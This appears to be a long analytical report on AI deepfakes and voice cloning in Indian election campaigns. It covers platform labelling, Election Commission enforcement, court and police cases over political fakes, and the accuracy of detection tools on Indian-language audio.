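Voice-cloning companies are in the best position to check consent because they handle the voice before anyone uses the clone. ElevenLabs required the speaker to read a prompt aloud before it made a higher-quality "professional" clone. For a quick clone from a short recording, users only had to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. Neither check covers what the clone later says, and a studio like Jadoun's, which uses open-source software, doesn't have to pass any check.

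Raina reports that ElevenLabs also banned a series of users after the Deepfakes Analysis Unit told the company they had used its tools to spread misinformation. Such bans require someone to notice the fake, trace it to the right company and report it.

### What platforms let through

Enforcement was poor during the 2024 election, even for paid advertising, which platforms can review before it runs. Rebelo found that a few days before Delhi voted, a Facebook page paid Meta to promote two videos that used cloned voices of news anchors to claim that a candidate in the city was far ahead in the polls. The page spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees ($54 to $60) on each video.

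Campaign groups also tested the platforms' ad review. Global Witness and Access Now submitted 48 ads with false claims about the election, such as wrong information about how to vote, to YouTube, which approved all of them. Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 inflammatory ads with AI-generated images to Meta, which approved 14. In both tests, the groups withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. Gupta and Mathews report that Meta also allowed political ads with anti-Muslim hate speech and calls for violence.

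In these tests, reviewers approved material that clearly broke the rules. The tests did not cover consent, but a company that approved calls for violence was probably not checking carefully whether a politician had agreed to a dub.

Ordinary posts did little better. Thomson Reuters Foundation found many Facebook videos that fact-checkers had already debunked but that carried the wrong label or none. One doctored clip, in which Modi seemed to ask people to vote for a rival party, was labelled "Partly False" even though Meta had an "Altered" category. "Partly False" suggests that Modi got some facts wrong, not that someone had tampered with the video.

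X relied on Community Notes, which users write and X displays only if contributors who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Karen Rebelo of BOOM told Thomson Reuters Foundation that many false posts had proposed notes that never appeared because other contributors objected to them. This is a particular problem for political deepfakes, since supporters of the party that benefits from a fake have a reason to vote against the note. A post with fake audio of a phone call between a politician and a YouTuber had over 91,600 views, and Rebelo found no note on it.

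WhatsApp did not moderate message content. Garimella told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding there had already been fact-checked many times.

Labelling and removal had not clearly improved by 2026. DAHRD found that Meta and X took no action on the Assam posts it had flagged. According to BOOM, at least 172 of the AI-generated posts, 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, stayed up without labels, as did all 31 deepfakes of Gogoi.

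### The Quint's audit of the 2026 campaigns

The best-known check on labeling in 2026 came from WebQoof, The Quint's fact-checking team. It searched social media by keyword for AI-generated videos about the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, covering January to April, and found about 19. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labeled any as AI.

Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK. Others came from Instagram pages with no stated party affiliation, such as assam.stories and politicspecharcha_. The team sorted them into four groups: attacks on opponents, propaganda, voter outreach and welfare messages, and miscellaneous items, mostly memes.

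The outreach videos were mild. A reel from the BJP in Assam celebrated the UNESCO listing of an ancient royal burial site, and Congress and the DMK used AI videos to present their manifestos. The Quint found no apparent misinformation in the manifesto videos, but the Election Commission's labelling rule still applied to them.

The attack videos were closer to malicious impersonation. One clip mixed footage of security convoys with an AI-manipulated scene in which Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, told an official that "the situation is going out of hand". The BJP's official Assam account posted a video of Gogoi and Rahul Gandhi, Congress's most prominent national leader, laughing and then running away from a crowd. Presumably neither man had agreed to appear, but the scene was probably too absurd to fool many people.

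None of these examples is a straightforward authorized deepfake, such as a leader's approved clone delivering a speech. The closest is an AI-generated video that the BJP in Assam posted in February, which showed the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at photographs of men in skullcaps. The party deleted it after an outcry. According to Rizwan, Sarma defended the video as "symbolic", so he evidently did not object to how it portrayed him. His approval did not protect Muslims in Assam, whom the video threatened.

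The audit shows that major parties posted synthetic material without labels after the Commission had told them not to, but not how often they did so. The team was looking for unlabeled videos and did not report how many labeled ones it skipped, so the fact that none of the 19 videos had labels doesn't mean the compliance rate was zero. The Quint also doesn't describe a single test for identifying AI-generated videos, though it had separately fact-checked some of the material.

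The platforms' duty to label under the amended IT Rules began on February 20, nearly two months into the audit. Some of the 19 may have been posted before then, when only the Commission's advisory and the platforms' own policies applied. The parties had less excuse, because the advisory had been in force since October.

Meta's labeling method helps to explain the gap. According to The Quint, the company promised in 2024 to add an "AI info" label when it detected industry-standard signals in a file or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Both depend largely on whoever made the clip. A party that removes these signals, or uses a tool that does not add them, can avoid the label by not disclosing the use of AI, unless Meta detects the clip another way.

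### The Election Commission's 11,000 posts

Official figures suggest much stronger enforcement. On April 19, 2026, the Commission announced that it had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links since calling the elections on March 15, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Assembly Polls*. That is about 300 a day across four states and Puducherry. Tamil Nadu and West Bengal had yet to vote, so the final number was probably higher.

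The 11,000 figure covers every kind of unlawful election post, although people sometimes cite it as a measure of action against deepfakes. The Commission mentioned its rules on AI in the same announcement but did not say how many of the posts involved AI, so the number could be a few dozen or several thousand.

The Commission's count of items "acted on" includes removals, FIRs, clarifications and rebuttals, and a rebuttal leaves the original post up. The Commission also counted posts and links, so one video shared by a hundred accounts could count a hundred times.

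DAHRD's findings from Assam seem to contradict the Commission's. The group documented 119 violations of election rules, 15 of them on Sarma's personal account, and found that none had led to a public takedown, warning or penalty. BOOM reported that the posts were still accessible weeks later.

Both accounts could be accurate. The 119 violations equal only about 1% of the Commission's total, and the Commission could have removed thousands of posts by ordinary users while leaving a chief minister's up. That would be a worse sign for the norm against impersonation than uniformly weak enforcement, because campaigns would learn that the rules don't apply to them. The Commission could settle the question by publishing how many of the posts used AI, who posted them and what it did about each one.

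### A comparison with American candidates

A larger study comes from the United States. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) assembled a dataset of 12,977 candidates for local, state and federal office from 2023 to 2025. They collected material from campaign websites, X accounts and emails where they could find it, and ran it through AI detectors. Unlike The Quint, they tested everything in their sample for AI, so they could calculate the share that was flagged.

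The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. Use rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House of Representatives. In mayoral races, the significant rise came a year earlier.

Hardly anyone disclosed AI-generated content. A search of the campaign websites found only one statement that a site contained it. The researchers also checked 505 posts on X whose images the detector had flagged, and none carried a disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

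The image figures are uncertain because the detector makes errors. When the researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated, its results differed from that study's labels on 21.7%. Most of these were AI images that it missed, but it also wrongly flagged about 5% of the whole set, or roughly one in ten of the real images. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the 6.1% of campaign images that it flagged. Its false-alarm rate on campaign images must therefore be lower, but some of the 505 posts may still have contained ordinary photographs with nothing to disclose. The trend is more reliable than the level, because the researchers used the same detector for every year.

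Twenty-six US states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their own state's law took effect, while accounting for what was happening in other states that year. Across all offices, they found no measurable difference in how much AI content candidates produced. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, but the researchers warn that this is not evidence that the laws caused the difference. A simpler comparison in the same study showed slightly more AI content where laws applied.

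The study doesn't show that labeling laws fail, because nearly all of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. A candidate who uses AI to write a web page or illustrate a post without disclosing it has usually broken no law. India's Election Commission requires a label on all synthetic campaign images, audio and video, deceptive or not, so an unlabeled AI illustration would usually be a violation there. The study also left out audio and video, so it would have missed voice clones and avatars.

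An audit of Indian party accounts would also face the difficulty of relying on campaigns' own paperwork. Only 129 candidates in the dataset had reported spending money on AI tools, and just four of them had paid for tools that generate images or other media. Free tools don't appear in spending reports.

### Phone calls and fakes that nobody reported

None of these counts covers phone calls. A voice-cloned call has no web address, no platform hosts it and no fact-checker can search for it. GNET's estimate of over 50 million AI calls before the 2024 election comes from outside the fact-checking system, and BOOM's 12 AI fact-checks from the same campaign cannot show whether it is right. Studios may have the best records. Jadoun's studio recorded and transcribed its calls, but a studio has little reason to hand over evidence that its clients' calls confused voters.

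A fake also has to arouse suspicion before anyone can count it, and a voter who is fooled as Bhati was has no reason to contact a tipline. As fakes become more convincing, people may report fewer of them, and the totals could fall while the problem gets worse. Totals can also rise because fact-checkers and readers have learned to look for AI, which may explain some of BOOM's increase in 2025.

This makes the totals a poor test of the worry about detection. If approved calls have made voters less suspicious of synthetic voices, they will report fewer malicious ones, so a decline in reports could mean either that the worry was unfounded or that it was correct.

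Officials could get a better count of approved material by drawing a random sample of posts from party accounts, checking each synthetic item for a label, and comparing the sample with the internal AI records that the Commission already requires parties to keep. This would give India its first real compliance rate and expose parties that leave clips out of their records. It would not find the anonymous accounts that post attacks on a party's behalf, which keep no records to inspect.

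## Police and court records: who was pursued and who was not

India has no law specifically against making deepfakes, so police who want to charge someone over a political one rely on older laws on identity theft, cheating, forgery, defamation and election offences. Approved cloning could make some of these charges harder to prosecute, because defendants can say they thought the politician had agreed, but that excuse doesn't help them against charges that don't depend on consent.

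### What a prosecutor must prove

The offences come from the Information Technology Act of 2000, the Representation of the People Act of 1951 and the general criminal code. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) replaced the Indian Penal Code on July 1, 2024, after that year's general election, so charges from the election use the old section numbers. The new code changed little of the substance of these offences.

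| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Would the portrayed person's consent defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft (IT Act, section 66C) | The accused dishonestly or fraudulently used someone's password, electronic signature or other "unique identification feature" | Usually |
| Cheating by personation (IT Act, section 66D) | The accused used a computer or phone to pretend to be someone else, and so tricked a person into handing over property or doing something likely to harm them | Not necessarily, because the victim is the person deceived |
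| Forgery (BNS, sections 335 and 336) | The accused dishonestly or fraudulently made a record that falsely appears to come from someone or to have their authority, intending to injure or defraud | Usually, because the record then has that person's authority |
| Defamation (BNS, section 356) | The accused published a claim about someone, knowing or intending that it would harm their reputation, and no exception applies, such as good-faith opinion on public conduct | Yes for the person portrayed, no for anyone else the clip attacks |
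| False statement about a candidate (BNS, section 175) | The accused published a false claim about a candidate's personal character or conduct, did not believe it, and wanted to affect the result | Not if the clip lies about a different candidate |
| Promoting enmity in an election (Representation of the People Act, section 125) | The accused stirred up hatred between groups on grounds such as religion or caste | No |

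In their basic form, none of these offences carries more than three years in prison, and a false statement about a candidate carries only a fine.

Consent matters most for forgery. A politician who orders a clone authorizes it, so an approved dub is not a forgery even if it misleads viewers about which languages he speaks. An impostor could claim to have believed that the politician had approved the clip, since the prosecution must show that the accused knew otherwise. The same excuse could work against a charge of identity theft. That charge could also fail if a face or voice does not count as a "unique identification feature" in the way a password does.

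The offence of cheating by personation could in principle cover an approved clone. Bhati might complain that a machine had pretended to be Rathore, but a court could decide that a message Rathore commissioned was his own. Bhati would also have to show that the call led him to hand something over or to do something likely to harm him. Saying goodbye at the end of the call doesn't meet that test, and voting for a candidate probably doesn't either. The fraudsters who used deepfakes of Vijay to ask the public for money would be much easier to convict.

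Election law also lets a court cancel a winner's election if the winner, the winner's agent, or someone acting with the consent of either published a false statement about a rival's personal character. To use this rule against a deepfake, a losing candidate has to prove what the winning campaign approved, which is difficult when parties work through consultants and middlemen.

### The Amit Shah video

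The best-known police case of the 2024 campaign concerned a video of Amit Shah, the home minister, that was probably conventionally edited footage rather than a deepfake. In it, Shah seemed to say that the BJP opposed reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes. According to the news agency ANI, he had promised to end reservations for Muslims in Telangana and protect the others.

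The Delhi police opened a case on April 28. *Delhi Police arrests Arun Reddy, who runs 'Spirit of Congress' handle* (Parashar, 2024) lists charges including forgery, identity theft, promoting enmity and making false statements about a candidate. The complaint came from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, which is part of the Home Ministry, according to ETV Bharat. The ministry also controls the Delhi police, so both the complainant and the investigators answered to Shah, the home minister, who appeared in the video.

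The Delhi police arrested Arun Reddy, who ran a pro-Congress account on X. Manickam Tagore, a senior Congress politician, said the police had held Reddy for 24 hours without disclosing the FIR, and called this an "authoritarian misuse of power". A Delhi magistrate released Reddy on bail about ten days after his arrest. Lokmat Times' *HM Amit Shah's doctored video* (2024) reports that she granted bail because the main allegation was that Reddy administered the WhatsApp group where the video first appeared, and nobody alleged that he had posted or circulated it himself. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

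Police in Telangana had already arrested five Congress workers. Congress governed the state, so these arrests are hard to explain simply as the BJP using the police against its rivals. However, arresting the workers in Telangana may also have kept them out of the Delhi police's custody.

Related cases in Telangana failed for reasons unrelated to consent. A BJP politician accused Revanth Reddy, the state's chief minister, of falsely claiming that the BJP would abolish reservations. The complaint also said he showed a morphed video of Shah, according to The News Minute's *Telangana HC quashes defamation case against CM Revanth Reddy*. Justice K. Lakshman of the state's High Court dismissed the case. He held that the speech was protected political criticism and that a party is not a "person" who can complain of defamation, Telangana Today reported.

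The police had even less evidence in another case, over alleged fake election videos, which also ended before trial. The defence argued that the complaint did not identify the video, the date or the platform, and that nothing in it amounted to identity theft or personation. Telangana Today reports that the state's lawyer said the complainant had been asked twice for evidence and had produced none.

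### Film stars who had endorsed nobody

In April 2024 the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh complained to police in Mumbai about videos in which they seemed to criticize Modi and support Congress. Khan's clip reused footage from an old television program. Singh's used a real interview in which he had praised Modi, and replaced what he said with different words in a cloned version of his voice.

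Both actors publicly denied making the endorsements, so it should have been easy to prove that they had not consented. Finding whoever made the clips was harder, and neither complaint led to a widely reported conviction. People who only shared the clips would also be hard to convict, because they could say they had thought the clips were real.

### Four posts on the eve of a vote

The publisher of the Maharashtra audio clips was easy to identify because the BJP's official account shared them in four posts within six minutes on the eve of the November 2024 vote. The party called the clips leaked conversations, but analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts suggest that at least three of them were AI-generated.

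The Election Commission is not known to have acted on the clips. Waghre notes that earlier that year the Commission had ordered X to take down posts and had reportedly written to the presidents of the BJP and Congress about other breaches of the Model Code.

The party had presented the recordings as real, so it could hardly have defended itself by saying that campaigns often use approved clones. Its best defence would have been that someone had fooled it too. That defence would depend on what the party knew, not on whether any politician had ever approved a clone.

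### The video of Modi's mother

The authorities moved much faster against the Congress video in which Modi dreams of his late mother. The Delhi police registered their case three days after the party posted it, and four days later the Patna High Court, Bihar's highest court, ordered that it stop circulating. The video had 7.1 million views by the morning of the order, according to Scroll.

Congress had marked the video "AI GENERATED" (Mishra, 2025, *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video*). The forgery charge therefore looks weak, since it is hard to argue that the party wanted people to mistake a labelled video of a dream for a genuine recording. The label did not affect the court's order.

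The lawyer Vivekanand Singh and others had brought the petition. They called the video defamatory and said it broke the limits on parties in the Representation of the People Act, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025). The judges relied mainly on the constitutional right to dignity instead. SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* reports their view that a constitutional democracy could not accept "humiliating a sizeable class of persons". Which class they meant is unclear, since the video was about Modi and his mother. The judges also told the petitioner to submit the clip on a pen drive, so they may have ruled before they had a copy on file.

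The order was temporary and did not settle whether Congress had broken any law. The judges set another hearing for October 15. Still, the order shows that an Indian court can act within a week of a clip's release.

### Complaints and retaliation in 2026

On June 22, 2026, the BJP's social media organizer in Kerala asked the state's police chief to open a case over a video of Modi. The organizer accused a Facebook account of using AI to alter footage of the G7 summit so that world leaders seemed to insult Modi. The party argued that such material goes beyond political criticism because its makers set out to mislead the public (Prokerala, 2026). Congress had won Kerala the month before, so the BJP was making its request to police under a rival party's government.

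Both parties' own accounts soon mocked each other with AI images. In September 2026 many people were using AI to give their photographs a 1980s look. Congress's Kerala unit posted an image of a bald man in the kind of van Bollywood kidnappers drive, with the caption "A Gujarat street in the 80s". The Malayalam outlet Manorama News (2026) describes the image as one of Shah, who comes from Gujarat. The BJP's Telangana unit replied with an image of a woman in a red dress dancing on a table in a bar in Lusiana, the Italian town where the Congress politician Sonia Gandhi was born. Kumar (2026) notes in *BJP & Congress Social Media War Using 80s AI Trend Goes Overboard* that the BJP post did not name anyone. Congress said it would take legal action.

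These were still images, and the parties did not hide who had posted them. A defamation charge would depend on whether viewers recognized Gandhi and whether the picture amounted to a claim about her or only a crude joke, not on whether she had consented.

### Three dancing politicians

Leaders' reactions to fakes have been no more consistent. In November 2023 Modi warned about deepfakes and reportedly asked OpenAI to flag them. He had seen a video that seemed to show him performing the garba, a traditional dance. Waghre points out that the video was real footage of a man known as Modi's double.

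Six months later Modi praised a dance video of himself that really was synthetic, apparently to mock the Kolkata police for calling a similar video of Mamata Banerjee "offensive, malicious, and inciting". By November 2025 he was asking the G20 summit in Johannesburg to restrict the use of AI in deepfakes. Although the BJP was warning about deepfakes, the head of its online operation had tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic.

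In September 2026, V. D. Satheesan, Kerala's Congress chief minister, responded calmly to an AI-generated video of himself leading state electricity board employees in a dance during a power shortage. The Instagram account that posted the video had labelled it as AI-generated entertainment, and it reportedly drew over ten million views. Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal and his "friend" Vijay, then asked how the law should deal with such videos. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026) says there is no automatic answer, since the video was labelled satire and did not ask anyone for money.

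None of the three politicians is known to have agreed in advance to a synthetic dance video. Modi praised his afterwards, but that is not the same as giving permission, and someone who made a similar video of Banerjee risked a visit from the police. People who make these videos are left to guess how the politician will react, which is a poor substitute for a rule about consent.

### What personality rights protect

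Politicians who don't want to wait for the police can sue. A living person can use personality rights to control the use of their name, face and voice. *Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026) notes that no Indian statute names these rights. Judges have developed them from constitutional rights such as privacy and from laws against misusing brands and creative work. Claimants usually ask for an interim injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. They must show that their case appears good, that they would suffer more without the order than the other side would with it, and that money could not repair the harm.

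Tharoor, the Congress politician who interviewed his own avatar in 2024, brought the clearest political case. While campaigning in Kerala in March 2026, he found deepfakes that showed him praising Pakistan's diplomacy. News organizations debunked them, but he said they kept spreading and had even fooled foreign journalists. He complained to the government and the Delhi police on April 2.

On May 8, four days after Kerala's votes were counted, Justice Mini Pushkarna granted the order in the Delhi High Court's *Shashi Tharoor v. Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026). She held that nobody could imitate any part of Tharoor's personality without his express consent, and barred the unknown makers from using his likeness in synthetic media for any "commercial, political, or malicious purpose". She also told X to block a link and gave the platforms three weeks to identify the uploaders. Meta had already blocked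 the Instagram links that morning.

Under this ruling, Tharoor can license an avatar and still stop an impostor, which is the distinction supporters of approved cloning would want. But the ban on any political use is broad enough to cover a labelled parody, and other judges have been much less willing to go that far.

Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament who left the Aam Aadmi Party for the BJP in 2026, asked for nearly the same protection. His application used the same phrase about his "highly refined vocabulary". In *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026), Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court took the preliminary view that the case did not concern personality rights. He wrote that to prove a violation, a claimant has to show an unauthorized use that would cause confusion and suggest an endorsement. Chadha's lawyer dropped the point and argued defamation instead.

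That is a harder case for a politician to win before trial. Prasad relied on a Supreme Court ruling that judges should not block material at this stage unless it is malicious or "palpably false", and on a long line of cases telling public figures not to be thin-skinned. He reviewed 52 items, most of which mocked Chadha's political decisions, and ordered the removal of six because they were profane and vulgar. He left the political satire up.

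A day later another Delhi High Court judge, Justice Jyoti Singh, was more generous to Ravi Kishan, an actor and BJP member of parliament. He complained about pornography that used his name and about invented quotations. He also objected to political mockery, including an AI video that made fun of his diction and clips that portrayed him as an incompetent representative. In *Ravindra Shukla alias Ravi Kishan v. Ashok Kumar (John Doe) & Ors* (2026), Singh granted an injunction before hearing from the people who had made the material. Her reasons did not distinguish the mockery from the pornography.

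The Delhi High Court has since tried to draw that distinction. In August it protected Alakh Pandey, the founder of an online tutoring company, against vulgar content and unlicensed commercial use, but warned that personality rights must not suppress caricature or parody (Bhatt, 2026, *Delhi HC*). In an order that appears to come from the same case, the court told the plaintiff's lawyer to list in a table which defendants had made money from the plaintiff's personality and which had posted sexually vulgar material. It also noted that satire and caricature might be protected speech (Delhi High Court, 2026). A wider examination of these cases was still pending in October (Hasan and Sara, 2026, *When Personality Rights Become Shortcut To Restrain Speech*).

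Other politicians have won court orders this year. *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports an order against deepfakes and false quotations. A Chandigarh court gave Meta 72 hours to remove a video that put the face of Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a Congress legislator in Punjab, on a fabricated body, according to *Court Orders Meta to Remove Defamatory AI-Generated Video of Punjab MLA* (OECD, 2026). LiveLaw (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of two AI videos that linked Saleem Iqbal Shervani, a former minister from the opposition Samajwadi Party, to an alleged gangster.

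| Politician | Party when the court ruled | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shashi Tharoor | Congress | Personality rights | Links blocked; platforms told to identify uploaders |
| Raghav Chadha | BJP | Defamation | 6 of 52 items removed |
| Ravi Kishan | BJP | Personality rights | Injunction granted before the makers were heard |
| Sukhpal Singh Khaira | Congress | Defamation | Video removal ordered within 72 hours |
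| Kangana Ranaut | BJP | Personality rights | Injunction against unauthorized use |
| Saleem Iqbal Shervani | Samajwadi Party | Defamation | Removal of two videos ordered |

Personality rights suit film stars better than politicians. A false product endorsement takes something the star could have sold, but much of what people say about politicians has to use their names and faces without permission. Requiring consent for all of it would let politicians decide who criticizes them. But if judges protect only against confusion about endorsements, as Prasad suggested, a realistic fake confession may not qualify, and its victim would have to prove defamation instead.

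These rights also do nothing for voters. Bhati could not use Rathore's personality rights to complain about Rathore's own call.

### Has anyone argued that deepfakes are normal?

None of the accused in these cases appears to have argued that they thought the politician had agreed, or that campaigns use cloning all the time. If approved cloning were making prosecutions harder, some of them should be making these arguments.

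This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few of the cases got far enough for anyone to present a full defence. The makers of the Tharoor clips had not been identified when the judge ruled. Defendants who did appear had better arguments available, so they had no reason to try a speculative one about what other campaigns do. Arun Reddy could point out that nobody accused him of posting the video, and Revanth Reddy could say that he was criticizing a party.

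Prasad's judgment comes closest to treating political AI content as ordinary. He wrote that AI "has become an instrument for voicing opinions across social media platforms", especially in politics. He therefore thought judges should look at whether each item violates someone's dignity until Parliament passes a strict law. That approach helps people who make synthetic videos of politicians. But he was discussing satire that Chadha had not approved, so he was influenced by the growth of unapproved material, not by the use of authorized clones.

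Tharoor's case is a small test of the opposite possibility. Two years after he publicly used a synthetic avatar of himself, the court still gave him broad protection against impostors. The test is limited because nobody was in court to bring up the avatar. Even if someone had, his interview with it was so obviously staged that it would have done little to suggest he had approved a speech praising Pakistan.

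Indian authorities also seem never to have prosecuted a campaign for deceiving voters with an authorized deepfake. Nearly all the cases began with a complaint from the person portrayed, that person's party or a supporter, none of whom would report an approved clone.

### Partisanship, anonymity and delay

Partisan enforcement explains the contrast between the Shah video and the Maharashtra clips better than consent does. The police pursued people loosely connected to a fake that embarrassed the home minister, but there is no sign that anyone pursued the governing party for fakes on its own official account. The Kolkata police protected their own state's chief minister in much the same way. Critics have also accused the Election Commission of favoring the BJP in disputes over voter rolls, which Waghre describes. Those disputes make the commission's silence over Maharashtra harder to excuse,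 though they don't prove that it was biased about deepfakes.

The civil courts look less partisan in their rulings than the police do in choosing whom to investigate. Three of the six politicians in the table belonged to opposition parties, and Chadha, who had just joined the BJP, got the least of what he asked for. But six cases are too few to rule out bias, and the Patna order benefited the prime minister.

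Anonymity matters most when a fake comes from an unofficial account. Tharoor and Chadha both sued unknown defendants under the name "Ashok Kumar", the Indian equivalent of "John Doe". Anonymity cannot explain the lack of action over Maharashtra, and it played no part in the exchange of images in September 2026, because the parties posted that material under their own names.

The cases also moved slowly. Tharoor waited 36 days from his complaint to the order, and the judge set the next hearing for October, five months later. Chadha found the material about himself around April and got a ruling in July. These delays help explain why there are so few verdicts, but not why the police opened one case within days and apparently never opened another.

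All three problems would exist even if no Indian politician had ever approved a clone. Supporting the prosecution claim would require at least one case in which police rejected a complaint because the politician's party used clones, or a defendant avoided punishment because they might reasonably have believed a clip was approved. The orders to identify uploaders make that defence more likely, since a named defendant will eventually have to explain where the clip came from.

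## Detection tests: what a detector can and cannot say about consent

Fact-checkers who suspect that a clip is synthetic usually run it through a detector. Engineers build a detector by training a model on many recordings, each labeled real or synthetic, until it picks up the traces that generating software leaves. Older audio detectors learn these traces directly from the sound wave or its frequencies. Newer ones start from a model already trained on large amounts of real speech, and they work better on voice generators that were missing from their training data.

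Video detectors use other traces. Many focus on faces, but a newer model called UNITE analyzes whole frames and can catch manipulated scenes with no people in them, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Shaastra also describes work by Mohan Kankanhalli at the National University of Singapore, who separates images into coarse and fine patterns. Generated images contain less fine detail than camera images.

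A detector usually gives a verdict with a score. Deccan Chronicle reported that when analysts tested a viral clip of Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's former prime minister, they got a 1% chance that the audio was real and a 31% chance that the video was. Neither score shows whether she gave permission, because detectors learn from recordings labeled real or synthetic, not approved or unapproved. Adding labels for approval would not help much. If Rathore's studio and an impostor used the same software to make the same message, the two files could be identical, and a detector would give them the same score.

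### Indian languages, phone calls and social media

The broadest recent results come from Neural Defend, a company that sells detection tools. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the company's audio detector on ten public test sets totaling 5.6 million recordings, without adjusting it for any of them.

| Test material | Synthetic clips caught | Real clips wrongly flagged |
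|---|---|---|
| Audiobook speech, mostly after phone, internet or file compression | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| Clones in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu | 99.998% | Not tested |
| Social media clips of public figures in 14 languages | 78.8% | 4.3% |
| The Hindi clips among them | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| Speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | 57.6% | 0.6% |
| Real recordings with 10 to 25% of the clip replaced | 26.7% | 0% |
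| Real recordings with less than 10% of the clip replaced | 4.0% | 0% |

Compression alone caused few problems. In the audiobook test, the detector correctly classified 99.96% of recordings compressed with Opus, which WhatsApp uses for voice. It did equally well with the compression used on 2G and 3G phone calls. It also correctly classified 99.69% of recordings that had been compressed twice, as happens when people move a file between platforms.

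The Indian-language result, which looks even better, came from a test set with no real speech, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 100%. The clones were made with three freely available tools, not the commercial voice generators that campaign teams in Bihar used.

Clips from social media are much harder to classify. They often have background noise, music or edits on top of the platform's compression, and the detector missed about a fifth of the fakes. On a scale where 1 means certainly fake, half of the missed clips scored 0.007 or less, so lowering the threshold would catch few of them without also flagging many more real recordings.

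A voter who plays a suspicious call on speaker and records it with a second phone gives fact-checkers re-recorded audio, the kind on which the detector caught fewer than 58% of fakes. None of the ten test sets includes Indian-language clones sent over a phone line, which is how Rathore's clone reached Bhati.

### What has changed since 2024

Election researchers had much less to work with two years earlier. *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) offered lawmakers an accessible evaluation of detection methods but reported no tests by SimPPL, the research group behind it. An appendix summarizes three tools. Sensity AI's detector flagged 968 of 975 profile pictures from fake LinkedIn accounts with over 90% confidence. The summary of Deeptrace mentions high accuracy without giving a figure. Truepic stores original photographs so that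 people can compare later copies with them, and is not a detector. The appendix gives no results for cloned speech or for any Indian language.

Detectors trained on older data often failed on Indian voices. Researchers usually compare detectors by their equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Selvarajan and colleagues cite rates of 8 to 93% for such detectors across Indian languages, and any rate above 50% is worse than guessing.

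Better test data has since become available. *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) supplies about 27 hours of real and synthetic audio from Indian speakers, who were missing from the best-known older collection. *BanglaFake* (Fahad, Asif and Sikder, 2025) adds more than 26,000 Bengali recordings, about half of them synthetic. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) covers newer generators that build speech from the codes used to compress audio. But in December 2025, *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) still found that detection tools were inconsistent across languages.

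### How the Deepfakes Analysis Unit handles a clip

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs the WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI material, does not rely on a single detector. ThePrint describes its procedure:

1. Staff review the clip. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools, some of them free and others supplied by partners.
2. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, staff send the clip to outside forensic and detection experts.
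3. After the experts reply, the unit publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the clip.

The unit needs several tools because their results often differ. The Quint tested a video that combined real Al Jazeera footage with altered audio. Hiya's detector gave the voice an authenticity score of 26 out of 100 and classified it as a likely deepfake, but Hive's tool detected no AI in the video. When the unit checked a four-minute video of Hasina for Newschecker, one audio detector labelled about 100 seconds "Not AI", while Hiya's classified the soundtrack as partly or fully AI-generated.

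It is less clear what the unit does when a clip turns out to be a party's own dubbed speech. If its tools worked on Tiwari's Haryanvi video, they would flag the mouth movements, and outside experts would probably confirm that someone had altered them. The unit could then report the video as AI-generated rather than as a deepfake, but it would have to ask the BJP before it could tell voters whether the party had approved the video.

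### The recordings of Palanivel Thiagarajan

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording that he attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. In it, a man accuses members of Thiagarajan's party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording fabricated and "machine-generated", and told people never to trust an audio clip without a source. The Hindu reported that he also cited technical analysis that he said showed the clip was not authentic.

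On April 25 Annamalai released a clearer, 56-second recording in which the speaker disparages the DMK and praises the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and noted that nobody had admitted to being the source. Annamalai said he was ready to prove in court that the audio was real, according to Swarajya, a magazine sympathetic to the BJP.

For its 2023 article *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, Rest of World had both recordings tested through a program run by Witness, which arranged three independent analyses.

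- **DeepMedia**, a detection company, could not reach a conclusion about the 26-second clip because of the noise. Its tool rated the 56-second clip authentic with 87% confidence. Its chief executive added that no system of the time could easily produce English in that southern Indian accent at such quality.
- **Researchers at the University of Naples**, led by Luisa Verdoliva, compared both clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speech from YouTube. The 56-second clip matched his voice throughout. The 26-second clip matched at first and then diverged, possibly because of noise.
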